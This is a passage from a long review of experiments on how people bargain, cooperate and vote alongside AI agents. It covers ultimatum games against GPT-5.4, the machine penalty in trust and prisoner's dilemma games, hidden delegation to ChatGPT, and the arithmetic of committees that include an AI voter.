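By the same estimates, people would not give up a whole pound to give another human a pound either, so generosity alone may not explain why first movers offered humans more. They may have been more cautious with humans. To see how the AI responded to different offers, Fu and colleagues presented GPT-5.4 with every possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted 62% of the time at 30 points, 84% at 34 and 98% at 38. When it refused, it usually proposed 60 points for the human, which were worth 36 by then. If the human took that counteroffer, the average earnings from each opening offer were:

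- for an offer of 30, 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36 = 57.1 points
- for an offer of 34, 0.84 × 66 + 0.16 × 36 = 61.2 points
- for an offer of 38, 0.98 × 62 + 0.02 × 36 = 61.5 points
- for an offer of 40, which it nearly always accepted, about 60 points

A first mover who cared only about money would thus have offered this AI an amount in the high 30s, and the actual average was 38.2. The difference between treatments may show only that people adjusted to what each opponent would accept. The difference was about 3 points and not statistically significant in the first five rounds, and about 4 points and significant in the last five. This increase is consistent with gradual adjustment but too small to establish it.

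The experiment cannot separate these explanations because, like the one by Anwar and Georgalos, it changes the label and the way of playing at the same time. Before play began, subjects predicted what others would offer, but not which offers others would accept. Paying subjects to predict acceptances would show whether they thought the AI would settle for less.

### Punishing a machine

Experience also changed how second movers responded. In the last five rounds, they were significantly less willing to accept unfair offers from humans than from the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that people come to see a human's low offer as deliberate and an AI's as less blameworthy. Consistent with this, subjects who played the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer of them said they had retaliated against unfair offers.

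*AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people. Participants blamed an AI less than a human for an unfair allocation of money. After an AI treated them unfairly, they were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair human in a later, unrelated decision.

Punishing GPT-5.4 by refusing an offer also could not improve its next one, because it started every round with no memory of the previous ones. Human first movers remembered refusals and could learn from them. People may be more willing to punish an AI when they know it will learn from their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people playing the ultimatum game gave up money to train an AI to be fair.

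### How far the Osaka results go

The 130 opening offers in each treatment come from only 26 people, so a few people who refused repeatedly could account for many of the 18 refusals. The effect of the beneficiary remains significant when the analysis allows for repeated choices by the same person, but the evidence is weaker than it would appear if every choice were treated as independent.

The AI also opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 games, so subjects never showed how they would respond to an insulting offer, such as 10 points. A second mover who refused could earn at most 40, and only if the first mover then agreed to take nothing. Refusing 40 was therefore almost certain to lose money. Fu and colleagues report that every refusal of the AI without a beneficiary lost money, compared with 11 of 15 refusals between humans. But this difference follows almost automatically from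 the AI's offers of 40 and is weak evidence about people's motives.

Another AI would probably have played differently. When Fu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to explain its opening offer, the share of offers of 40 fell from 97% to 75%, and one offer in ten was the theoretical 16. One typical explanation was that refusing could bring the second mover at most 16 points, because 100 points would be worth only 16 at stage 3. This overlooks stage 2, where 100 points would be worth 40. The model was also generous, given that its prompt told it to earn as many points as possible. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI distribute the pie?*, found more generally that language models making ultimatum offers give up a large share of what they could earn, and even more when the responder is human.

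Fu and colleagues mentioned the beneficiary only indirectly, to avoid hinting at the behaviour they hoped to see. They told subjects that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings and left them to infer that their opponent's points could affect someone else's payment. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known this, but 15 said it had not influenced them much. A plainer statement might have influenced first movers too.

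The payment rule also halved the stakes, since a subject's own points counted only half the time. Subjects therefore had less to lose by refusing, which should have led to more refusals. Instead, they refused far less often, so lower stakes cannot explain the result.

### Experiments that disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions on whether people refuse unfair offers more often from a machine than from a person. In an early experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, summarised in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, people refused unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a human, though they still refused many of the computer's offers.

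In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Some algorithms imitated human behaviour and others maximised their own gains, but subjects' behaviour generally did not depend on which kind they faced or whether it was explained to them. Subjects were more willing to forgo money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

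Both the Ozkes and Osaka experiments found that a beneficiary matters, but only the Osaka experiment found that people offer an AI less. One possible reason is that subjects in the Ozkes game played only once, so they couldn't learn what an algorithm would accept. The Osaka subjects played ten rounds, and the difference in offers was clear only in the later ones.

Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found that people playing 21 rounds of the ultimatum game refused disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a human. They also felt worse after a bad offer from the AI, whereas the Osaka subjects reported less anger at bad offers from an AI. But they refused offers in their own favour more often when these came from a human. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*,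 likewise found that responders demanded more from a language model than from a person.

The range of offers may account for some of this. Borthakur and colleagues studied fair, disadvantageous and advantageous offers, while the Osaka AI nearly always offered the same mildly unfair split. People may not mind when a machine offers them 40 points out of 100 but still resent an offer of 10 or 20. The rules also differ. In an ultimatum game, the responder can object only by refusing, but a second mover in Osaka could make a counteroffer and might still reach a deal. Testing the first explanation would require the Osaka AI to make both small and large offers, and the human first movers' offers to match them.

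People may also object to a machine before they receive any offer. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders in an ultimatum game choose whether to bargain with a human, a human with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI system. Many responders preferred a human even when this cost them money.

This doesn't contradict the Osaka result, because participants there couldn't choose their opponents. Someone who would pay to avoid a machine may still accept its offer when no human is available. An experiment that assigns partners measures how people treat a machine they can't avoid, but doesn't identify those who would rather have a different partner.

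*Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), which Fu and colleagues summarise, used a more realistic task. Human retailers bargained over a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. The outcomes resembled those known from bargaining between humans, except when the retailer bore the inventory risk (the loss on unsold goods) and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In that case, the AI suppliers obtained higher prices and a larger share of the gains.

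In Osaka, by contrast, the humans gained when they moved first against an AI. One likely reason is the difficulty of the task. Anyone can see what 40 points out of 100 means, but a retailer facing uncertain demand has to judge how price and quantity together affect expected profit. A language model may be better at that calculation, or the human may be less sure when to refuse.

### What people think is appropriate

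People may hold an AI that bargains for a company or a customer to different standards than they would a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured those standards. Participants rated how socially appropriate choices were on a four-point scale and earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected choice matched the most common rating. The bonus gives people a reason to report what they believe others think, which is how the method identifies a shared norm.

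In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 was in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that the person had left the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate. But when the recipient got £7 or less, participants rated the split as less appropriate if the model had chosen it than if a person had. The difference was largest when the recipient got £4, at about a third of the gap between neighbouring answers on the scale.

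The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. Their answers about unfair offers did not differ significantly between offers from a person and offers from a language model. For offers of 6 or more out of 10, they considered it more acceptable to refuse a model than a person. They also had no objection to a language model refusing an unfair offer on a person's behalf.

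The norms for unfair offers agree with the early rounds in Osaka, where people refused humans and the AI about equally often, but they do not explain why Borthakur and colleagues saw more refusals of an AI's bad offers. For generous offers, the norm allows people to refuse an AI more readily than a human, yet Borthakur's subjects refused the AI less. People may consider it acceptable to refuse a generous offer without wanting to do so themselves, because refusing, unlike rating, costs them a lot.

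The 97.6% acceptance rate in Osaka may also depend on the beneficiary having had no say in the AI's offer. In the norm experiments, the person who gained from the split had delegated the decision to a language model and so shared some responsibility for it. The Osaka beneficiary had not chosen the AI or told it what to offer, and would have lost money if the second mover refused. People may spare someone in that position and still punish a company that uses an AI to drive a hard bargain. No Osaka treatment included a beneficiary who had instructed the AI, so the experiment did not test this.

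### What structured offers leave out

The Osaka subjects could give the AI only a number. In commercial negotiations, people also give reasons, make promises, threaten to leave and claim to have a better offer elsewhere. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports that purchasing departments already use AI chatbots to negotiate less critical purchases, and a supplier who faces one can try to persuade it.

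What bargainers say matters most when one side knows something the other does not. Both players in Osaka knew the size of the pot and what delay would cost each of them, so they had little to reveal or hide. A used-car buyer does not know the seller's lowest price and has to infer it from what the seller says. If the seller is an AI, the buyer's opinion of it may then affect the price. In experiments with imagined purchases, summarised by Fu and colleagues, Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm named the price, because they thought the algorithm was better informed.

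The timing of concessions also carries information. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compares human and AI negotiators in natural language and in exchanges of numbers, and measures when each side makes concessions and how rigidly it holds its position. Human negotiators vary their pace and flexibility to exploit informal cues and differences in power. They have little chance to do this in a game that allows at most three offers, and nearly nine-tenths of those games ended after one.

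In Chen and Huang's study, the AI suppliers gained an advantage only when the two sides were limited to structured offers, which suggests that messages can change which side does better. Human retailers may have used messages to argue for a lower price in return for bearing the risk, or the model may have conceded more easily to an argument than to a numerical offer.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models negotiate both sides of a supply contract, with up to ten rounds of offers. The main patterns persisted when the models could exchange only structured offers, without messages. If removing messages matters when a human is bargaining but not when two models are, the human's use of words is probably responsible for the difference. The two experiments used different games, so the comparison is only suggestive. Adding a chat box to half of the games in an experiment like the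 one in Osaka would test this explanation directly.

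## Cooperation, trust and the exploitation of machines

People usually give up money when they refuse a machine's offer, but in a prisoner's dilemma or trust game played once, they gain money by treating their partner badly. These games therefore test whether people hold back from exploiting a machine, as they often do with a person. Anwar and Georgalos summarise a review of 138 papers by Chugunova and Sele (2022), which found that people cooperate less with machines, respond to them less emotionally and make less effort to imagine what they are thinking. In the experiments below, this machine penalty ranges from nothing to about 40 percentage points.

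People may defect against a machine to protect themselves because they expect it to defect. They may instead expect it to cooperate but feel no guilt about exploiting it. Or they may place no value on the money it earns. In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, for example, subjects gave almost no weight to a machine's earnings when no person received them.

If pessimism causes the penalty, it should disappear once people have seen the machine cooperate. If the cause is that nobody benefits from the machine's earnings, the penalty should disappear when a person receives them. If the cause is a lack of guilt, the penalty could survive both changes, because the machine that cooperated still cannot be hurt and the person who receives its earnings has done the subject no kindness. The guilt and earnings explanations are still hard to separate, since a subject who thinks nobody loses from a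 defection has little to feel guilty about.

### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

For *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments in which 1,975 people each played one game once, against either a human or an AI agent. The AI reproduced the choices of earlier human players, so both kinds of partner behaved alike and the researchers could label them truthfully. In most of the games, subjects also predicted what their partner would do.

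Their trust game is a simplified version of the standard one. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth 2 cents. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. These players already knew that their partner had cooperated, so they cannot have been protecting themselves against a machine that might defect.

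| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant. The game of chicken is a further test, because pessimism about the partner should make people cooperate more in that game. Two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 20. When the partner cooperates with probability p, a subject earns 70p + 20(1 − p) on average by cooperating and 100p by defecting, so cooperating earns more only if p is below 0.4. A subject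 who wanted the most money and expected the machine to defect would therefore have cooperated, yet the cooperation rate was 13 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human.

In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Someone who expects the partner to cooperate would lose money by defecting, but would still finish ahead, 50 points to 0. If people mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would defect here too. Karpus and colleagues found that people were not significantly less cooperative with an AI than with a human, and concluded that people exploit an AI for the money rather than to outdo it.

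The evidence is strongest in the trust game, where chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the gap between second players. It is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The researchers used one-sided tests there, which look only for a drop in cooperation, and under the more common two-sided test neither result would quite be significant at the 5% level. The stag hunt experiment had only about 100 subjects per group, so it could easily have missed a small penalty.

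It is also unclear whether the second players in the trust game were exploiting kindness, since a first player who trusts may simply be hoping for 70 points instead of 30. The ninth experiment therefore used a game in which one move is a pure favour. The first player passes the decision to the second, who can either stop the game or pass it back. Passing it back is risky and cannot earn the second player anything extra. The first player then chooses between two stars each and keeping all four, with each star worth 50 cents. Of the first players who got this far, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI, but they reported this after choosing, so it does not prove that feeling less guilty led them to take the money.

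Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust and chicken games to check whether it would matter if the AI's money had a recipient. They told some subjects that the agent earned money for an institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game. In the chicken game they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution and goodwill during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is only a weak test of whether people care who loses, because the loss fell on an institution rather than a particular person.

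The penalty looks different from ordinary prejudice against outsiders. In earlier research that Karpus and colleagues cite, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them. In the AI experiments, participants expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a human.

Exploitation on this scale would make trusting people a bad choice for a machine. An AI that moved first in the trust game would earn an average of 0.34 × 70 = 24 points by trusting the second player, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. A human in the same position would earn an average of 0.75 × 70 = 53 by trusting. The researchers warn that machines that learn from their own dealings with people may come to cooperate less.

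### Guilt in the United States and Japan

Almost all the early experiments of this kind used subjects in Western countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans who had played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier study. The participants in Japan played the same games, with translated instructions and payments of similar value.

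American subjects cooperated less with an AI than with a human, while Japanese subjects cooperated equally with both. The Americans also felt bad about exploiting a human but not about exploiting a machine, whereas the Japanese felt much the same about exploiting either.

Machines have as little use for money in Japan as in the United States, so that alone cannot explain a penalty found in only one of the two countries. Guilt fits the result better, because the difference in guilt appeared only in the country where the penalty did. But a comparison of two countries cannot establish a cause. The two groups also came from different recruitment websites and took part at different times, although the researchers describe them as demographically similar.

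This result surprised the researchers, who had preregistered the prediction that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans. One possible reason for the difference is the Japanese tradition of animism, in which objects can have souls. But the researchers also cite a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and Korea view robots less favourably than people in Western countries do, which makes a general liking for robots a doubtful explanation.

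### When ChatGPT decides for a person

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak and colleagues designed the games so that treating the AI badly would cost a person money. Their 2,905 players met in pairs, and one player in each pair had ChatGPT's support. ChatGPT sometimes made that player's decision, but both people always received the money from one randomly chosen game. Another 647 people judged whether a human or ChatGPT had made various decisions.

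In the conditions that disclosed ChatGPT's role, the player without support made each decision twice, once assuming the other person was deciding and once assuming ChatGPT was.

| Game and measure | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, share who trusted | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
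| Coordination game, share who chose the most common option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Second players in the trust game also returned less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. The researchers combined the decisions from all five games into an index of how much those decisions contributed to the players' earnings. When chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, the index fell from 0.69 to 0.65, about a fifth of the standard deviation between subjects.

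The penalty therefore remains when a real person gets the money, so indifference to a machine's earnings cannot fully explain it, though it may contribute. The 7-point drop in the prisoner's dilemma is about half the drop that Karpus and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ too much for that comparison to settle whether it does.

Pessimism also contributes somewhat here, unlike in the American experiments. An index of belief in the partner's kindness fell from 0.66 to 0.61 when ChatGPT decided, and subjects rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. The coordination game is the clearest case, because players need to choose the same option and gain nothing by exploiting each other. Subjects who chose the most common option less often were probably unsure what ChatGPT would pick.

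The stag hunt results also cast doubt on the idea that the penalty appears only when people can gain by exploiting their partner. Cooperation fell by 6 points, as it did in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, but with nearly 2,000 people making both decisions, the drop was clearly significant. The earlier experiment may have been too small to detect it.

It is uncertain why people trusted one AI as much as a human and the other less. In the first experiments, Karpus and colleagues told subjects that the agent was being developed to reason like a human, whereas people already had opinions about ChatGPT. Subjects who make decisions about a human and ChatGPT one after the other may also feel that their two answers ought to differ. Karpus and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each subject only one kind of partner.

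The researchers also tried to make ChatGPT a better representative of the person it decided for. In half the conditions, players first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT decided in line with the answers. Their partners knew this but treated the AI no better.

The penalty disappeared when subjects did not know whether the person or ChatGPT had decided. Players could delegate to ChatGPT without their partner finding out, and they did so 41% of the time. The earnings index was 0.69 with a partner known to be human and 0.65 with ChatGPT, so if subjects had weighted the two possibilities by their likelihood, it would have been about 0.67. It was 0.71, slightly higher than with a known human. Subjects said afterwards that they expected others to delegate, so they had not overlooked the possibility. They may have been unwilling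 to risk treating a person badly, but the experiment did not test this.

Players delegated almost as often, 38% of the time, when their partner would know, but partners treated those who did so worse. Someone who lets an AI decide therefore has a reason to hide it. The judges could tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones only when they also read the written reasons for them, which suggests that hiding it would often work.

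### An agent that sometimes defects

If people exploit an AI because they expect it to cooperate, making it more cooperative may not help. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* with 1,152 students at universities in three Chinese cities. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged two messages each way before choosing. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player 10.

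The AI partners all ran on GPT-4 and differed only in the character described in the prompt. The cooperative agent was told to care about the other player's payoff and feelings, and the selfish agent only about its own payoff. The fair agent was told to value fairness and both players' payoffs, but to put its own payoff first.

Subjects who knew their partner was a machine cooperated with the fair agent about as much as other subjects did with humans. Cooperation was almost one standard deviation lower with the selfish agent and about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agent, even though the latter almost always cooperated. Many subjects apparently chose the extra 10 points over cooperating with it. Pessimism can hardly explain this, because subjects saw the result of every round and could learn that such machines acted as promised.

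The fair agent reached an agreement to cooperate in 87.5% of its games, more often than pairs of humans did. But once they had agreed, people broke their word to it more often than to another human. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall cooperation was similar. People were probably still biased against machines, but the agent's skill at getting agreements made up for it.

The final version of the paper, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), also relates human cooperation to how often the agent broke its promises. According to the fitted curve, people cooperated most when the agent broke a little under a fifth of them. But the curve combines all three characters, which also differed in their messages and in how often they cooperated, so it doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary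 how often the agent breaks its promises while keeping everything else about it the same.

Wang and colleagues paid subjects for correctly guessing how often others in their group cooperated. These guesses predicted a subject's own cooperation better than anything else measured, and subjects who met the fair agent gave the highest guesses. Among subjects who made similar guesses, those playing with humans cooperated at least as much as those playing with agents. Believing that everyone else cooperates with machines therefore seems to reduce the penalty but not always remove it.

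The researchers repeated the experiment with subjects who knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. The fair agent again did as well as a human, and the gap between humans and the other two agents shrank by at least half. These results broadly match those for hidden delegation to ChatGPT, although these subjects could often tell from the conversation whether their partner was a human or a machine.

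People may also cooperate with machines when there are consequences for not doing so. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game in which players could reward or punish one another. Either option alone increased cooperation with partners that subjects believed were machines, but only the two together made subjects cooperate with them as much as with humans.

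### When cooperation pays

A selfish player gains by exploiting a cooperative machine in a single game, but can lose points overall if the partner remembers, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos used. In each round, mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points and mutual defection earns each 17. A lone defector gets 37 and the other player gets nothing. After every round there is an 80% chance that the game continues, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

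Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. A subject who always cooperates with this partner expects to earn

30 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.8² × 30 + … = 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points.

A subject who defects from the start gets 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, or 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points on average. The subject therefore gains an extra 7 points in the first round but gives up 52 points later.

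If the chance of another round is δ, cooperation pays when

30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 30 ≥ 37 − 20δ, so δ must be at least 0.35. At δ = 0.8, two players who both threaten to punish defection can easily sustain cooperation.

Subjects may still fail to cooperate, because mutual defection also sustains itself. Nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects, so a subject's choice depends on how they expect their partner to play.

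| Subject's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, a subject earns more on average by starting with cooperation when 150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 17/62, or about 27%. A subject who wants the most money therefore needs only modest confidence that the partner plays grim trigger.

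### One conversation with GPT-5.2

The October 2026 version of Anwar and Georgalos's paper covers 234 subjects, who each played seven of these games. Of those subjects, 180 played against GPT-5.2.

| Partner | Chat | Subjects | Rounds in which subjects cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
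| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of the games, and the human was almost always the first to defect. The AI opened nearly every game by cooperating and then mostly copied the subject's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Defecting lost these subjects money, because a subject who always defects against tit-for-tat expects 105 points instead of 150. Their behavior therefore differs from the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, although it looks similar. Many subjects had probably misjudged how the AI would respond, or had not worked out how much they would lose by defecting.

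A conversation can correct that mistake. Once the AI has said that it will cooperate as long as the subject does, the subject has a good reason to start by cooperating. This is a point in favour of explanations based on expectations, at least when people deal with the same partner repeatedly. However, Anwar and Georgalos did not ask subjects what they expected, and they name doing so as the next step.

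With GPT-5.2, talking again before every round made almost no difference to cooperation. But in Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment (2024), repeated conversation between humans raised cooperation by about 11 points compared with a single conversation. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that humans use later messages to repair an agreement after someone defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first.

Players' messages often predicted their actions. In the games with GPT-5.2, players who had said they would cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94% to 98% of the cases that tested it. Players carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures combine the human's messages with the AI's, and the AI stated such rules far more often, so they are weaker evidence about human honesty than they seem.

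The comparison with human partners shows no machine penalty. People cooperated more with the AI than with humans over all seven games, but in the last three the rates were 83% with the AI and 80% with humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI also played and chatted differently from the human partners, which may mask an effect of the partner's identity. No group of humans played each other without chat, so it is unclear whether the 49% cooperation rate without chat includes a penalty.

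Anwar and Georgalos relate their result to the finding by Qin and colleagues (2025) that people respond well to AI when it seems capable and the task does not call for personal treatment. An agent that announces a simple rule and keeps to it may meet both conditions.

### How the human benchmark changed the conclusion

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos drew the less favourable conclusion that people cooperate with an AI but never come to trust it as they trust one another. That version covered only the 126 subjects who had chatted with GPT-5.2 and compared them with 108 people from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment. In the last three games, cooperation with the AI was about 82% whether subjects chatted once or before every round. Between humans, it was 94% with one chat and 99% with repeated chat.

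The October version included its own human control group, in which cooperation reached only 80% in the last three games. Cooperation with the AI had barely changed. The apparent penalty disappeared because the new human pairs cooperated much less than the borrowed pairs used in the earlier comparison.

The borrowed experiment also used a harder game. Its basic payoffs were the same, but each player learned the other's choice through a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and the payoffs depended on that signal. On average, mutual cooperation earned 27 points instead of 30, and mutual defection 19 instead of 17. This raised the confidence a subject needed to cooperate from 27% to 40%. That should have reduced cooperation, yet the people who played this version cooperated more. Something else must have differed between the two groups of humans, such as the kind of students who took part or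 how they used the chat.

The two versions also describe people's strategies differently. In March, Anwar and Georgalos emphasised that many subjects seemed ready to punish the AI for a single defection. In October, they reported that when subjects chatted before every round, their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation against the AI and tit-for-tat against humans. The data can hardly be used to choose between these descriptions of play against the AI, because someone who always cooperates and someone who plays grim trigger make the same choices until a player defects. In the games in which subjects chatted with GPT-5.2, fewer than one round in six came after a defection.

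With repeated chat, the two groups in which humans played humans differed by 19 points in the last three games, more than the 17-point gap that the March version attributed to the partner being an AI.

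## Voting alongside an AI

In most of the games described so far, a person could gain money at the machine's expense. Committee experiments can remove that temptation by paying every member the same amount when the committee makes the right choice. Each person then only has to decide how far to rely on the AI, and can vote against it, vote with it, or abstain and let it decide. That decision is difficult because a vote matters only when it changes the outcome.

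### When a vote matters

Economists call a vote pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how everyone else votes. Suppose a voter gains $10 if a certain candidate wins, and has a 5% chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting is worth 50 cents on average, so someone who cares only about money votes only if voting costs less than that. More generally, a voter with a benefit B, a probability π of being pivotal and a cost c should vote when c is less than π × B. But π depends on how many others vote, and they are all making the same calculation.

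Experimenters test this theory by giving each subject a favoured candidate, a prize if that candidate wins and a cost of voting. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) describes one such experiment by Levine and Palfrey. Turnout was lower in larger electorates, where a single vote is less likely to decide the result, and higher when subjects expected a close race. It was also higher among supporters of the less popular candidate, as the theory predicts, because supporters of the favourite can rely on one another to vote.

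Pivotal voting can also lead a juror to vote against their own evidence. Suppose three jurors start out thinking guilt and innocence are equally likely, each gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and a conviction must be unanimous. If one juror's clue points to innocence and the other two vote as their clues suggest, the first juror's vote matters only when both of the others vote to convict. Two clues then point to guilt and one to innocence, so there is a 70% chance that the defendant is guilty. A juror who wants the correct verdict should therefore vote to convict.

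Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested a jury model of this kind in small committees. Their subjects were equally well informed and could not abstain. When one member of a committee is an AI, some members may be much better informed than others, and the less informed ones may do best to abstain.

### The swing voter's curse

In 1994, almost a million people in Illinois voted for a governor but skipped a question about the state constitution that came first on the same ballot. The time and effort of getting to the polls cannot explain this, since they were already in the booth. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer suggested that these voters were leaving the decision to people who knew more. An uninformed voter may cancel out the vote of an informed one who wants the same thing, a problem the economists called the swing voter's curse.

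Battaglini and colleagues ran the first laboratory test with 56 Princeton students, who voted in groups of seven. A die roll determined whether a group faced jar 1, with six white balls and two red, or jar 2, with six white and two yellow. Each student privately drew one ball on a computer screen and had a 25% chance of getting a coloured one, which identified the jar. A white ball gave no information. The students then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone in the group, including those who abstained, earned 80 cents if the majority picked the right jar and 5 cents if it did not.

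If the two jars are equally likely and all the other uninformed students abstain, an uninformed student can lose by voting but cannot gain. When one student is informed, an uninformed vote for the same jar does not change the result, while a vote for the other jar creates a tie and turns a certain win into a coin toss. When nobody is informed, a guess is no more likely to be right than the coin toss that would otherwise settle the tie.

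In other rounds, the experimenters told students that a computer would cast two or four extra votes for jar 1 in every election. A single informed vote for jar 2 would then lose. Uninformed students could offset the computer's votes by voting for jar 2, but if they all did so, jar 2 could win when jar 1 was correct. The theory therefore predicts that only some of them will vote. The table shows what uninformed students did when the jars were equally likely.

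| Computer votes for jar 1 | Predicted votes for jar 2 | Actual votes for jar 2 | Actual abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% | 91% |
| Two | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| Four | 76% | 77% | 19% |

The results clearly contradict a simpler theory, that people vote when they feel confident and abstain when they don't. Under that theory, uninformed students would abstain however many votes the computer cast. Battaglini and colleagues also ran sessions in which jar 1 was slightly more likely, with a probability of 5/9. When the computer cast four votes, 58% of uninformed votes still went to jar 2, the less likely jar. The simpler theory did better when the computer cast no votes. About 20% then voted for jar 1, mostly in one of the two sessions.

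These students adjusted sensibly to a machine whose votes they could predict exactly. But members of a committee with an AI agent would usually know only that it is often right, and they might suspect that it favours someone.

### A committee of two people and an AI

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between two options, one of which is correct. Two members are people who are each right 70% of the time, and the third is an AI that is right 90% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and a coin toss settles ties.

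If all three vote for what they think is right, the majority is correct when the AI is right and at least one person agrees with it, or when the AI is wrong and both people are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.819 + 0.049 = 86.8%.

The AI alone would be right 90% of the time. The two people would correct it in 4.9% of cases but wrongly overrule it in 8.1%, so the committee does better if they both abstain.

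| Who votes | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Only the AI | 90.0% |
| The AI and one person | 80.0% |
| The AI and both people | 86.8% |
| Only the two people | 70.0% |

The second row makes the decision harder. Both people abstaining is an equilibrium, and so is both voting. In either case, a person who switches alone lowers the committee's chance of being right to 80%, from 90% if both were abstaining or 86.8% if both were voting. It is therefore sensible to abstain only if a person trusts the AI and expects the other person to trust it too.

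The AI also has to be a good deal more accurate than the people before they should both abstain. If the AI is right with probability p and each person with probability q, abstaining is better when

p / (1 − p) > (q / (1 − q))².

For people who are right 70% of the time, this means an AI that is right more than 84.5% of the time. The result also depends on mistakes being independent. If people are unusually good at the cases the AI gets wrong, this calculation underestimates the value of their votes.

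### How distrust changes abstention

Suppose the AI may be biased, meaning that it ignores the evidence and always votes for the same option. Nobody knows which option it favours, and each is equally likely, so a biased AI is right half the time. If the chance of bias is 10%, the AI is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, and abstaining is slightly better than a vote by all three, which is right 85.1% of the time. If the chance is 35%, the AI is right only 76% of the time, and a vote by all three is better, at 80.9%. Voting becomes better than abstaining once the chance of bias exceeds about 14%.

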